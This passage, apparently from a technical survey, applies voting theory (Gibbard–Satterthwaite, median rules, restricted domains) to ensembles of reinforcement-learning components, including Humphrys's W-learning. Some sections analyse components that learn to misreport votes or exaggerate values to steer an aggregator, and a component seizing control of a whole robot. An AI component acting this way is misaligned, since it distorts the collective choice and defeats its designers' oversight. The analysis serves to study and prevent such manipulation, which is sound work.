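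If the aggregator makes a new draw at each step, a component's best policy depends on the others' policies. In the two-step example, suppose each component values its four trajectories at 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, and every draw selects each component with equal probability. After L, B and C would choose L and A would choose R. Choosing L first leads to LL with probability two-thirds and LR with probability one-third, for an expected value of 1 to A. Choosing R first leads to RR with probability two-thirds and RL with probability one-third, for an expected value of 1.67. So if the first draw selects A, it should choose R, even though its favourite trajectory is LR. If B and C would instead both choose R after L, A should choose L first.

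B can again exploit this by committing to R after L. Choosing L first is then worth 2 to A, so A switches. The table gives the probability of each trajectory and the expected value for each component.

| Rule | LL | LR | RL | RR | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw per episode | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| One draw per step | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 1.44 | 1.11 | 2.00 |
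| One draw per step, with B's commitment | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 1.89 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

The commitment raises B's expected value from 1.11 to 1.67, and C bears most of the resulting loss. Each draw is a random dictatorship, but the rule for the whole run is not, because different components can control the two steps. This would not matter if preferences were separable, since each component would prefer the same action at a step whichever component controlled the other step.

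### The doomsday button

Ecoffet and Lehman raise a different objection to random draws. They imagine an agent that acts on three moral theories, weighted by the designer's degree of belief in each. Two theories with a combined weight of 99.9% strongly oppose a certain action, while the third, with a weight of 0.1%, strongly favours it. For example, the third theory might oppose all technology, and the action might shut down the internet forever. Ecoffet and Lehman call this action a "doomsday button".

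A random dictatorship gives the third theory control with probability 0.001 at each draw. If the agent draws again at every step and the button stays within reach, the probability that it has pressed the button after T steps is 1 − 0.999^T. This is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000, and it approaches certainty as T grows. Under action voting, the agent would never press the button in this case.

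One remedy is to draw a complete policy once, before deployment, which keeps the total risk at 0.1%. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice. Many teams might deploy agents, and each agent would add an independent draw. A designer who later revised the weights would also have to draw again. Drawing once per episode also lets the risk accumulate, but over episodes instead of steps.

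They direct the objection at all random voting systems that give each theory influence in proportion to its weight. Some strategy-proof lotteries avoid the button by giving up proportional influence. For example, a weighted majority vote on a random pair of actions never selects the button, because the button loses to every alternative. But if one theory has a weight of 60%, as in their example, the action it prefers wins every vote, so the other theories have no influence.

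A designer could also remove the button from the available actions, and a random dictatorship over the remaining actions would still be strategy-proof at each decision. Letting the components vote on whether to remove it would be riskier, because a component's best vote could depend on what the button's supporter would choose instead. Some components might prefer the button to that alternative.

### Voting problems inside decision processes

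Researchers apply the theorems to machine learning by showing that a learning problem contains a voting problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a decision process with a single state and one action for each option in the vote. Each of the k human labelers represents a voter. The construction gives a labeler a reward of 1 for their favourite action, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest, with small differences that preserve the ranking.

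Any ranking can be represented in this way, so a strategy-proof training method would give a strategy-proof voting rule. If the method picks actions without using chance, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships and rules with at most two possible outcomes. A dictator's favourite action might be everyone else's last choice, with a total reward of about 1, while the action the others prefer would have a total of nearly k. This difference gives the shortfall of (k − 1)/k.

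The paper's proof for random policies has a gap. It treats every strategy-proof lottery as a mixture of dictatorial and duple rules, but Gibbard's theorem also allows unilateral rules that are not dictatorial. One such rule draws a labeler and picks one of their top two actions with equal probability. In the proof's example, all labelers share a second choice, so this rule selects it half the time and gets about half the best possible total reward. The bound would hold if the example hid the shared option among many others that each labeler likes almost equally, because any rule of this kind would then rarely select it.

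The same paper avoids the impossibility by assuming a condition similar to separability. It describes actions by numerical features and assumes that a policy can score high or low on each feature independently of the others. The training method takes the median of the weights that labelers give each feature, then favours or avoids the feature depending on the median's sign. With an odd number of labelers and perfect estimates, this is a majority vote between two options on each feature, so honesty is optimal. With limited data, labelers may still gain from lying, but the bound on that gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons per labeler. The independence assumption is demanding, because an action that improves one feature will often worsen another.

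*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorems to longer tasks. Several people each demonstrate a trajectory, and a robot uses all the demonstrations to choose its own trajectory. With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many trajectories, so the procedure is a game form that turns the demonstrated trajectories into a lottery over trajectories. By Gibbard's 1978 theorem, if everyone has a dominant demonstration, the procedure must be a mixture of unilateral and duple rules.

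They also show how a person could manipulate a common method in which the robot imitates the average features of the demonstrations. If one person wants the robot to visit a place six times and two others each demonstrate three visits, the first person can raise the average to six by demonstrating 12. Fickinger and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best false demonstration efficiently, so computational difficulty offers little protection against manipulation.

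Their solution is to collect demonstrations that also matter to the people giving them, for example when they are doing their own work. If rewards are whole numbers between 0 and M, and people value their own demonstration more than M times as much as the robot's trajectory, every procedure becomes strategy-proof. Putting a smaller weight on the demonstration also helps. In a plurality vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, giving the demonstration and the robot's choice equal weight reduces the share of possible preferences that allow manipulation from one-third to one-ninth.

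In both papers, people make the reports. The constructions show that a decision process can contain a voting problem, but they do not show that a trained component could replace one of these people.

### Whole policies as options

*Policy Aggregation* treats complete policies as the options. It describes a policy by its state-action frequencies, where d(s, a) is the proportion of time that the policy spends taking action a in state s. If later rewards count for less, later steps also count for less in these proportions. The expected return for component i is then

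Jᵢ = Σ d(s, a)Rᵢ(s, a),

where the sum is over all states and actions and Rᵢ is the component's reward function. Returns are therefore linear in the frequencies. If one policy's frequencies are halfway between those of two others, so is its return, for every component.

Drawing one component per episode can produce different behavior from drawing a new one at each step. In the two-step example, one draw per episode gives LR, LL and RR probability one-third each. A single random policy with the same average frequencies chooses L first with probability two-thirds. After L, it chooses L or R with equal probability, and after R it always chooses R. If a new component is drawn at each step, the probability of choosing L after L rises to two-thirds, because C might control the second step. With one draw per episode, C never controls the step after L because it chooses R first.

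In principle, each component could rank all the deterministic policies, and an ordinary voting rule could combine the rankings. But two actions in each of 30 states already give 2^30 policies, or about a billion. *Policy Aggregation* therefore measures a policy's rank by volume. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and a policy's rank for a component is the fraction of this region's volume that the component ranks below that policy. The Borda rule then picks a policy whose fractions have the highest total. Multiplying one component's rewards by ten does not change the result, because the component still ranks the policies in the same order. Some of these voting rules are computationally hard to apply exactly, so the researchers use integer programming.

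Since a component's ranking of complete policies depends only on its rewards, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is easier to apply to policies than to single steps. The theorem's exception for two options also applies to policies. If a designer prepares two complete policies without using the components' reports, the ensemble can choose between them by a single majority vote, which is strategy-proof however many steps follow. However, choosing which two policies to offer gives the designer a great deal of influence. In the two-step example, RR wins a vote against LL, but LL wins a vote against LR.

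## Whether components can hold any ranking

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes an unrestricted domain, meaning that each component can hold any ranking. But a deployed ensemble encounters only the profiles that its components produce in the states it visits, and the profiles used in the proof may never occur.

### Future components and existing systems

Three components that rank ten actions have (10!)³ possible profiles, or about 5 × 10¹⁹. A system that makes one decision per second covers at most 32 million of them in a year.

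The theorem's unrestricted domain suits a designer who expects to retrain or replace the components and wants a guarantee that covers components that don't exist yet. An analyst of one frozen ensemble only needs to know whether a component could gain by misreporting at the profiles that arise in that ensemble, which the theorem doesn't settle. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that no impossibility result can hold for every distribution of profiles, because a distribution might include only profiles where no voter can gain by lying.

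The analyst can directly check whether any component in a profile would gain by reporting a false ranking. With three actions, each of three components has five false rankings, so 15 tests are enough for one state. Under action voting with ties going to x, a component can gain by lying only if the three components vote for three different actions and at least one of them ranks x last, which happens in 36 of the 216 profiles. If an ensemble never splits three ways, its components never have a reason to lie, although the same aggregator would be manipulable with other components. The analyst has to repeat the check after retraining, and its results apply only to the states tested.

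### What rewards and training can produce

If designers can choose rewards freely, they can produce any ranking at any state. To see this, pick the Q-values qᵢ(s, a) that each component should have for every state and action. The aggregator turns these values into a policy π. Now give component i the reward

rᵢ(s, a) = qᵢ(s, a) − γ E[qᵢ(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π takes there. When γ is below 1, a reward function and a policy determine the on-policy values uniquely, so component i's on-policy values are exactly qᵢ. Neither the environment nor the aggregator rules out any profile, as long as rewards can depend on both the state and the action.

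Many reward functions depend only on the state the system reaches, which can narrow the possible rankings. Suppose action y leads to the same results as x half the time and as z the other half. The value of y is then the average of the other two, so the only possible strict rankings are x, y, z and z, y, x. For the same reason, a policy whose state-action frequencies lie halfway between those of two others can never be a component's sole favourite.

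A shared reward further limits which rankings the components can hold. If every component's estimates are within e of the true values, all components agree on the order of any two actions whose true values differ by more than 2e. Suppose the true values of x, y and z are the averages in the running example, 4.67, 7.67 and 3.33. If all errors are below 1.5, every component ranks y first, so any aggregator that respects unanimity picks y and no component can gain by misreporting its ranking. If errors can be as large as 2, all components still rank y above z, but x could come anywhere. A majority vote between x and y is then strategy-proof, and it never picks an action when there is another that every component ranks higher.

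Shared training data can also make the components agree when their errors are large, because they may all be wrong in the same direction. But their errors may differ more in states that were rare in training.

### How few rankings force a dictatorship

Even if most rankings are ruled out, a good strategy-proof rule may still be impossible. In *Dictatorial Domains*, Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999) call two options connected if one allowed ranking places them first and second, and another places them second and first. The set of allowed rankings, or domain, is linked if the options can be listed so that the second is connected to the first and each later option is connected to at least two earlier ones. They prove that, with three or more options, every unanimous and strategy-proof rule on a linked domain is dictatorial.

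With m options, a linked domain needs only 2m − 3 connections. Each connection takes two rankings, so 4m − 6 rankings are enough.

| Options | All rankings | Rankings in the smallest linked domain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 34 |
| 50 | about 3 × 10⁶⁴ | 194 |

Only the top two places matter for this condition, as one step of the proof shows. Suppose there are two components, and component 1 ranks x first and y second. Suppose also that, given this report, component 2 can make z win but cannot make y win. If component 2 ranks y first and z second, z wins. Component 1 could then rank y first, and y would win by unanimity. Component 1 prefers y to z, so it gains by lying. To rule out every such case, the proof needs rankings that put different pairs of options in the top two places.

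Even smaller domains can also force dictatorship. *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship* (Panda, Pramanik and Saxena, 2025) describes one with eight rankings of four options. The rankings come from placing the options on a circle and reading them in either direction from each starting point. Pramanik (2015) weakens the definition of a connection and shows that the result still holds. According to Panda and colleagues, nobody has yet found a general condition that identifies exactly which domains force dictatorship.

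With three options, removing just one ranking is enough to escape the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose that no component ever has the ranking x, z, y, so any component that ranks x first ranks y second. Consider a rule that gives A its favourite if that is y or z. If A's favourite is x, then y wins if B and C both prefer it to x, and x wins otherwise. A cannot gain by lying, because it gets its second choice at worst, and it can only get x by ranking x first. B and C cannot gain by lying either, because they affect only a choice between two options. In the running example, this rule picks y. If A's true ranking were x, z, y, it would get its worst option and could gain by ranking z first.

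This rule is not dictatorial, but A has much more power than B or C. *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (2022) notes that a domain can allow a non-dictatorial strategy-proof rule without allowing one that treats all voters alike.

Aswal and colleagues also apply their theorem to votes on subsets of candidates, where separate votes on each candidate are strategy-proof if preferences are separable. They find that when some subsets are not allowed, for example because voters can elect only a limited number of candidates, strategy-proofness typically requires a dictatorship even if preferences are still separable. A robot that votes on each step separately could face the same problem if it had only enough fuel to choose R a few times.

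Panda and colleagues study rules that only have to prevent a voter from gaining by switching two neighbouring options in its ranking. When every ranking is possible, this weaker requirement and unanimity still force a dictatorship, so limiting components to such small lies does not help. But in the circular domain, no two of the eight rankings differ by a single switch, so every rule meets the weaker requirement, including rules that treat all voters alike.

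Chance can also allow more rules on a restricted domain. Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2014) show in *Random dictatorship domains* that a linked domain does not always force a random dictatorship, and that forcing one requires substantially stronger conditions. Some domains therefore allow unanimous and strategy-proof lotteries that are not random dictatorships, even though the only deterministic rules with those two properties are dictatorships.

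### Actions on a line

The best-known way around the theorem requires the options to lie on a line, like doses of a drug from low to high. It also requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each component ranks options lower as they move away from its favourite in either direction. Hervé Moulin's *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980) is the classic study of voting with such preferences.

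If x, y and z lie on a line in that order, single-peakedness rules out the two rankings that put y last. In the running example, A's favourite is x, B's is z and C's is y, and none of them ranks y last, so their rankings are single-peaked. The single-peaked domain isn't linked, because no ranking in it has x and z in the top two places.

The median rule lines up the components' favourites and picks the middle one, which is y in the example. This rule is strategy-proof. Suppose one of three components is choosing what to report, and the other two report favourites l and h, with l to the left of h or equal to it. If the component reports a favourite between l and h, that option wins. If it reports one further left, l wins, and if it reports one further right, h wins. An honest report therefore gives the component its favourite option from l to h. In the example, A can only choose between y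 and z, and it gets y by reporting x. The same argument works for any odd number of components, with l and h as the middle two of the others' favourites.

The median also beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote, because more than half of the components have their favourite at the median or to its left, and they all prefer the median to anything further right. The same holds in the other direction. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) proves that if all rankings are possible, and there are at least three voters and m ≥ 3 options, no strategy-proof lottery can guarantee such an option a probability above 2/m. With fifty actions, the guarantee is at most 4%, while the median rule picks the option every time.

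Under other aggregators, components with single-peaked preferences can still gain by lying. In the running example, A still gains by exaggerating under value averaging. Under action voting with ties going to x, a component can gain by lying in 12 of the 64 single-peaked profiles, or 19%, compared with 17% of all profiles. Components can also gain by lying when the proposed actions are averaged. If three components want to steer 0, 5 and 10 degrees to the right, the average is 5 degrees, but the third component can raise it to 10 by proposing 25. The median stays at 5 for any proposal above 5 from the third component.

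A designer can adjust the rule by adding fixed proposals before taking the median. The rule remains strategy-proof because these proposals don't depend on any component's report. For three components choosing a dose, adding two fixed proposals at the lowest possible dose makes the rule pick the lowest dose that any component proposes. Fixed proposals can also produce compromises. If only A and B vote and the designer adds a fixed proposal at y, then y wins, which is worth 6 to A and 7 to B. A random dictatorship with equal probabilities would have an expected value of 5 for each.

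The order of the options has to be the same for every component at a given decision, and it must not depend on their reports. It can change from one decision to the next.

Doses, speeds and temperatures often suit the median rule because both too little and too much are bad. Steering suits it on an open road, but not when an obstacle is straight ahead, because a component may then rank going straight below turning left or right. If some states produce such rankings and others produce single-peaked ones, all six rankings of left, straight and right are possible. Panda and colleagues show that combining single-peaked preferences with their opposite, in which options get better with distance from a worst point, also forces a dictatorship when the line has more than three options. Fixed proposals can also be dangerous here. If one component proposes left, another proposes right, and the designer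 has added a fixed proposal to go straight, the median is straight and the car hits the obstacle.

Estimation errors can add small bumps to values that would otherwise be single-peaked. If a component's values all lie within e of a single-peaked curve, it can gain at most 2e by lying under the median rule. Suppose the other reports confine the outcome to the range from l to h, and the component's favourite, p, lies to the left of l. An honest report then makes l win. If the curve peaks at l or further left, it falls from l onwards, so no option between l and h can be more than 2e better than l. If the curve peaks to the right of l, it is at least as high at l as at p. The component then values l at most 2e less than p, its favourite, so again no option can be more than 2e better than l.

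When an action combines several numbers, such as a steering angle and a speed, a designer can take the median of each number separately. This is strategy-proof if moving either number away from a component's favourite always makes the action worse for that component, whatever the other number is. Chatterji and Zeng (2019), in *Random mechanism design on multidimensional domains*, study this kind of preference and find that it also allows lotteries that, unlike random dictatorships, compromise systematically. But a component that wants to go slowly only on sharp turns fails this condition, because its preferred speed depends on the steering angle.

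Preferences that are linear in a money-like payment are another restricted domain, but using them requires the aggregator to make payments.

### Limits on the strength of preferences

Lederer allows every ranking but restricts the utilities behind it. His rule that tolerates one dissenter is part of a family. For k components, the rule picks an option with certainty if all but at most d of them rank it first, where d is less than half of k. Otherwise it draws a component at random and picks its favourite. Let u(1), u(2) and u(m) be the utilities of a component's best, second-best and worst options. The component can never gain by lying if

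u(1) − u(2) ≥ d(u(2) − u(m)).

To derive this condition, consider the worst case for honesty. Suppose that k − d − 1 of the other components rank this component's second choice first, and the remaining d rank its worst option first. An honest report leads to a random draw worth

[u(1) + (k − d − 1)u(2) + d·u(m)]/k.

If the component instead ranks its second choice first, that option wins with certainty and is worth u(2). Comparing the two values gives the condition above.

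With three components, d can only be 1, and only C meets the resulting condition in the running example. Like B, A can gain by ranking y first, which is worth 6 to A, compared with 5.33 for the random draw.

The condition becomes stricter as the rule allows more dissenters. On a scale from 0 for the worst option to 10 for the best, the second choice can be worth at most 10/(d + 1), which is 5 for one dissenter and 1.67 for five. Lederer's other rule avoids this problem. It picks the option that more than half of the components rank first, if there is one, and otherwise draws with equal probability from all the options that at least one component ranks first. Its condition does not depend on the number of components, but it becomes stricter as the number of options grows, because the gap between the best and second-best options must be at least as large as the sum of the gaps between the second-best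 option and each option below it.

These restrictions are hard to avoid. Lederer shows that, for three components, no rule can do all of the following if the gap between the best and second-best options is smaller than the gap between the second-best and third-best:

- pick an option with certainty when two components rank it first;
- never pick an option that every component likes less than another;
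- remove the incentive to lie for components with those utilities, whichever options they attach to.

A's and B's values both fall in this range. Lederer used a computer to find a more complex rule for four components and three options, which works if the first gap is between half and twice the second. That rule would protect components with A's or C's values but not those with B's.

Near-ties between the two best options are the hardest case, and Q-values often produce them. Suppose a component can collect a reward of 1 now, collect it one step later, or never collect it. With a discount factor of 0.99, these options are worth 1, 0.99 and 0. Lederer proves that when the gap between the top two is this small, no efficient rule that is safe for such components can give a widely supported option much more probability than a random dictatorship would. If nine out of ten components rank an option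 first, a random dictatorship picks it with probability 0.9, and no such rule can guarantee it more than about 0.92.

Lederer's impossibility result for rules that always pick an option that beats every other by majority vote, when one exists, applies only to four or more options. With three options, one such rule is an exception if components value their second choice exactly halfway between their best and worst. It picks the head-to-head winner if there is one, and otherwise gives each option a probability of one third. That lottery is worth exactly as much as the second choice, so a component would gain only if its favourite won instead. But the component already supports its favourite in every head-to-head vote, so it can't do any more to make it win.

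The exception disappears if the gaps are even slightly unequal. Suppose A still values x, y and z at 10, 6 and 0, but B ranks the options y, z, x and C ranks them z, x, y. Each option then loses one head-to-head vote, so the result is the lottery, which is worth 5.33 to A. If A instead ranks y above x, y beats both other options and A gets 6.

### How common manipulable profiles are

Researchers have also studied how common manipulable profiles are when voters' rankings are independent and all rankings are equally likely. They measure how far a rule is from being strategy-proof by ε, the smallest fraction of profiles at which its outcome would have to change to make it so.

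Friedgut and colleagues proved a result of this type for three options. They showed that if a profile, a voter and a false ranking are chosen at random, the lie benefits the voter with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible outcomes. *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) extended this to four or more options for neutral rules, which treat all options alike.

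Neutrality is often unrealistic for an ensemble. An aggregator that breaks ties alphabetically or blocks unsafe actions does not treat all actions alike. With three components and three options, no deterministic rule can treat both the components and the options equally, because there is no fair way to settle some three-way ties. Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed this assumption. For k voters and m ≥ 3 options, they showed that the fraction of manipulable profiles is at least

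ε¹⁵/(10³⁹ k⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

They also showed that a voter can find a successful lie with non-negligible probability by randomly reordering four neighbouring options. Computational difficulty therefore cannot hide all manipulations, even with many options.

The formula gives no useful estimate for a small ensemble. With three components and three options, the bound is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰, but there are only 216 profiles, so even one manipulable profile makes up about 0.5% of them. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimize them. They aimed to show that the fraction of manipulable profiles cannot shrink exponentially as the number of voters or options grows.

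The assumption that rankings are random is a more basic problem. If five components each ranked fifty actions at random, they would have five different favourites in 81% of decisions. Components that had learned anything useful from a shared reward would agree far more often. Friedgut and colleagues acknowledge that real votes may be far from uniform, and that only a few voters might be able to manipulate effectively even under their assumption.

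Trained ensembles could therefore have either fewer or more manipulable profiles than these models suggest. Components with a shared reward may agree on the best action in nearly every state. Components with conflicting rewards may repeatedly produce the profile in the running example, where B could gain by lying under action voting with ties going to x. An analyst can check a particular ensemble by recording the components' rankings as it runs and counting how often one of them could gain by lying.

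## Whether a component's output is a freely chosen report

A count of manipulable profiles shows how often a component would gain by submitting a false ranking, but not whether it could submit one, which depends on what produced its output.

### Two conditions for a report

A component's output is a freely chosen report if it meets two conditions:

- The output can vary while the component's preferences stay fixed.
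- Something selects the output for its effect on the ensemble's choice, as judged by those preferences.

Training could do the selecting, and so could a process that keeps some components and discards others, or a component's own reasoning when it decides.

Suppose a heating system averages three thermometers, and one of them reads two degrees too low. The error makes the room warmer, but nothing selected the low reading for that effect. If a tenant holds ice against the thermometer to get more heat, the tenant has selected the low reading for its effect, so the tenant, rather than the thermometer, is manipulating the system.

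The first condition requires some evidence of a component's preferences other than its output. If an analyst infers a policy's preferences entirely from its action probabilities, any change in the probabilities counts as a change in preferences, and no output can be a false report of them.

### Where the training signal goes

A training signal passes through the aggregator if a component's output can change the ensemble's action and the resulting reward determines whether training reinforces that output. The table compares four ways of training an ensemble.

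| Arrangement | What training rewards | Does the signal pass through the aggregator? | Does the output meet both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components learn separately, then a designer freezes and combines them | Own reward when acting alone | No | No |
| Components learn together from one shared reward | Shared reward after the ensemble's action | Yes | No, because no component has a separate interest |
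| Each has its own reward and outputs a value estimate | A close match between the estimate and the observed return | No | No |
| Each has its own reward and learns its vote as an action | Own reward after the ensemble's action | Yes | Yes |

When components learn separately, their training ends before the aggregator has any effect. In the running example, under action voting, B would do better by voting for y instead of z, but its frozen parameters produce a vote for z every time. The theorem still implies that a different output would serve some component better at some profile. That matters in practice if someone can replace the component. A company that supplied B could supply a version that votes for y, and the company would then be the voter.

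In joint training, the signal passes through the aggregator, but training reinforces a vote only if the shared reward rises. A component cannot learn to gain at the others' expense, because it has no reward of its own. The individual outputs may also stop being meaningful on their own. Suppose three value networks learn by fitting their average, Q̄, to the shared return G. The error is (Q̄ − G)², and its derivative with respect to each component's output is (2/3)(Q̄ − G), which is the same for all three. If an action's true value is 6, outputs of 6, 6 and 6 fit perfectly, but so do 30, −10 and −2. The component that outputs 30 is not exaggerating, because it was not trained to estimate the value by itself.

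When each component fits a value estimate to its own returns, the aggregator affects which actions the component can learn about. But the update moves the estimate towards the return that followed, whether or not a different estimate would have led to a better return. Suppose the task ends after one action, the ensemble uses value averaging, and A overestimates x at 20 instead of 10. The total for x is then 24, compared with 23 for y, so x wins and A receives 10. Because the overestimate led to x being chosen, A now has a return that corrects it. With a learning rate of 0.5, A's estimate falls to 15, the total for x falls to 19, and y wins the next time.

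Underestimates can last longer. If C's values are 9, 10 and 0, and A mistakenly values y at 0 instead of 6, the totals are 19 for x and 17 for y. The ensemble picks x, which is better for A, and never tries y unless it explores. A's error therefore persists and looks just like a manipulation, but its benefit to A is not why it survived training. If A underestimated its favourite action and the ensemble stopped choosing it, that error could also persist and leave A worse off.

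A component that learns its vote as an action is instead trained on the outcome its vote produces. Suppose B tries each vote in turn while A votes for x and C votes for y, with ties going to x. If B votes for x or z, the outcome is x, which is worth 0 to B. If B votes for y, the outcome is y, which is worth 7. An algorithm that reinforces rewarding actions will make B more likely to vote for y. B's preferences don't change, since its reward function still ranks z first. Training selects the new vote for its effect on the ensemble, and B can learn it without a model of the other components or a concept of lying.

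Ecoffet and Lehman's method, Nash voting, trains votes in this way. Each moral theory gets a budget for the episode. At every step, it submits a positive or negative number for each action, and larger votes use up more of its budget. The ensemble weights each theory's votes by the designer's degree of belief in that theory, then takes the action with the largest total. Each theory learns to vote in ways that increase its own total reward.

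A designer can also let components choose only part of their output. Ecoffet and Lehman show that, under certain assumptions, Nash voting becomes a form of variance voting if each theory must use its Q-values as its votes but can choose their scale and offset. A theory can then make all its preferences look stronger, within its budget, but it cannot change the proportions between them.

### W-learning

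Components can compete for control without being free to exaggerate. Humphrys's doctoral thesis, *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1997), describes W-learning, a method for robots with several conflicting goals. Each component has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. In state s, component i proposes the action aᵢ with its highest Q-value and attaches a weight Wᵢ(s). The robot carries out the proposal with the highest weight.

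Humphrys considered letting a component raise its weight whenever it lost, but this would cause an "arms race" in which all the weights grew without limit. Lowering the winner's weight would also fail, because the winner would eventually lose its lead and the weights would go up and down forever.

W-learning ties the weight to a measured loss instead. Suppose component k wins, and the robot reaches state s′. Every other component i receives its own reward rᵢ and updates its weight:

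Wᵢ(s) ← (1 − α)Wᵢ(s) + α[Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max over b of Qᵢ(s′, b))]

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) is the value that i predicted for its own proposal, and the expression in parentheses estimates the value it got from k's. The difference is i's loss when its proposal is not carried out. If k stays in control, i's weight approaches its average loss. *W-learning*, an earlier paper by Humphrys, sketches a proof that the competition eventually settles in every state. The leader can keep changing only if the winning weight keeps rising, and that weight cannot exceed the largest possible loss.

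In the running example, suppose A starts in control with a weight of 0 and the learning rate is 1. The ensemble picks x, which gives B 10 less and C 6 less than their favourites would. Their weights rise to 10 and 6, so B takes control. B picks z, which gives A and C each 10 less than their favourites would. Their weights rise to 10, equal to B's, so B stays in control if ties favour the current leader. The ensemble ends up with z, which A and C both rank last. If B had started in control with a weight of 0, A or C would have taken over and kept control. Humphrys also gives an example where the final winner depends on who starts.

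C would gain if it could choose its own weight. A weight of 11 would put it in control and replace z, which it values at 0, with y, which it values at 10. A and B could then respond with higher weights. Under W-learning, C's weight stays at 10 because that is how much C loses when the ensemble picks z. The update does not compare the rewards from different weights, so it cannot select 11 for its higher reward.

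Components cannot choose their proposals strategically either. Each component proposes the action with its highest Q-value, so B cannot support y to keep x from winning. Humphrys briefly considers letting a component that cannot win support another one instead. He warns that, if the votes were added up, a majority could outvote a minority that cared strongly about a decision.

W-learning thus fails the second condition for a report, although its weights can vary while a component's reward function stays the same. The method is not strategy-proof, because some components would gain by misreporting the Q-values behind their weights if they could freely choose them. W-learning prevents exaggeration by fitting the Q-values to experience.

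One experiment shows that the weights can fall as well as rise. Humphrys simulated a house robot that had to clean up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers and keep out of the family's way. One component earned a reward for identifying people, and another for keeping strangers in sight. Both had reason to approach someone unidentified. In seven of the eight possible directions to such a person, the identifying component's weight settled between −0.11 and −0.19. It did better when the robot did not follow its choice of action, because the other component was already steering the robot toward the person. In the eighth direction, the roles were reversed. A component that simply maximized its control would not have lowered its weight in this way.

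The leader's weight does not change while it stays in control. An obeyed component has an expected loss of zero, so updating its weight would lower that weight until another component took over. However, without updates, a leader that starts with too high a weight can keep control indefinitely. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996), a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, avoids this by starting all the weights at zero or at random negative values.

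The measured losses can also be wrong. Like Q-learning, the update rule assumes that the component will choose all the later actions. Suppose a component is one step from a goal worth 1, the discount factor is 0.6, and the leader moves the robot one step further away. The component's Q-values assume that the robot will then walk straight back and reach the goal two steps late, for a value of 0.36, so the measured loss is 0.64. If the leader never lets the robot return, the true loss is 1, and the component's weight understates its loss even without any misreporting.

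### Values that the aggregator reads directly

Ecoffet and Lehman point out that an aggregator could avoid reports by computing each component's preferences directly. In their variance voting, the aggregator reads each theory's Q-values, so the theory cannot submit anything else.

Inspecting values directly works well for components with fitted values. An aggregator that always uses the true ranking does not need to be strategy-proof. Inspected values can be inaccurate, but the inaccuracies can be lies only if something selects them for their effect.

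For example, Humphrys also tested the house robot with a simpler rule, W=Q, under which it carries out the proposal with the highest Q-value. If components could choose the numbers they reported, any of them could take control by reporting a large enough one. Yet the robot scored 15.313 points per 100 steps under this rule, compared with 13.446 under W-learning. The components had learned their Q-values before they competed and had no way to inflate them afterwards.

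Even when the components' values are honest, there is still a choice of rule for selecting an action. In an example from Humphrys, one component values two actions at 1.1 and 1, and another values them at 0 and 0.9. W=Q chooses the first action because 1.1 is the highest single value, which gives a total of 1.1. W-learning chooses the second action, for a total of 1.9, because the second component would otherwise lose 0.9, while the first loses only 0.1. W=Q did better in the experiment, and Humphrys suggests that this was because the house robot rarely faced such conflicts.

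Inspection also does not prevent someone from choosing a component for its values. Suppose A's designer values x, y and z at 10, 6 and 0, but trains A on rewards that give it true values of 20, 6 and 0. An aggregator that reads these values accurately and averages them will pick x instead of y. A has not misreported anything, but its designer has gained just as if A had exaggerated.

Humphrys found that the scale of the rewards can have a large effect. Multiplying a component's rewards multiplies its losses under any given leader, and therefore its weight. In one simulation, a robot had to carry food to a nest and avoid predators. One component earned rewards for picking up food, one for reaching the nest and one for escaping predators. With rewards of 0.7 for food, 0.1 for the nest and 0.5 for escaping, the robot collected 7.22 pieces of food and met 0.05 predators per 100 steps. When the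 reward for escaping was 0.7 instead, it collected only 0.37 pieces per 100 steps and met no predators.

### How strategic choice can return

Selection among components can favour exaggeration even when each component's training does not. For the house robot, Humphrys used a genetic algorithm to search for the best reward scales. The algorithm started with 60 random combinations, then kept and varied the more successful ones for 30 generations. Under W-learning, the best combination gave the component that watched strangers a reward of 0.60 and the one that put out fires 0.67. Under W=Q, the rewards were 0.14 and 1.00. Some of this difference may be due to chance, but the search selected for how strongly each component competed under a particular aggregator.

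This search ranked combinations by the robot's overall score, so it did not favor any one component. A designer could instead test frozen versions of A under value averaging and keep those that earn the most reward by A's true values. A version that outputs 20 for x earns 10, while an accurate version earns 6, so the designer would keep the exaggerating version. The second condition would then hold, even though no version changes its own output.

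Selection for control could have a similar effect. Humphrys considers a robot that keeps generating new components at random during its lifetime. A component with very large differences between its rewards could take over the whole robot, until an even stronger one replaced it. He does not consider this a serious problem for engineers, who could restore an earlier version of the robot. That remedy depends on someone noticing the takeover, so it would be less useful if the new component controlled only a few rare but important states.

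Continued training can also bring exaggeration back, depending on what it rewards. If A keeps fitting its estimates to observed returns, an estimate of 20 for x falls back towards 10. If training instead adjusts A's output to increase A's reward, A receives 10 whenever it outputs more than 19 for x and 6 whenever it outputs less, so nothing pulls the output back to 10. The network and the aggregator could be the same in both cases, so an analyst cannot tell from them alone whether A's output is an estimate or a strategic vote.

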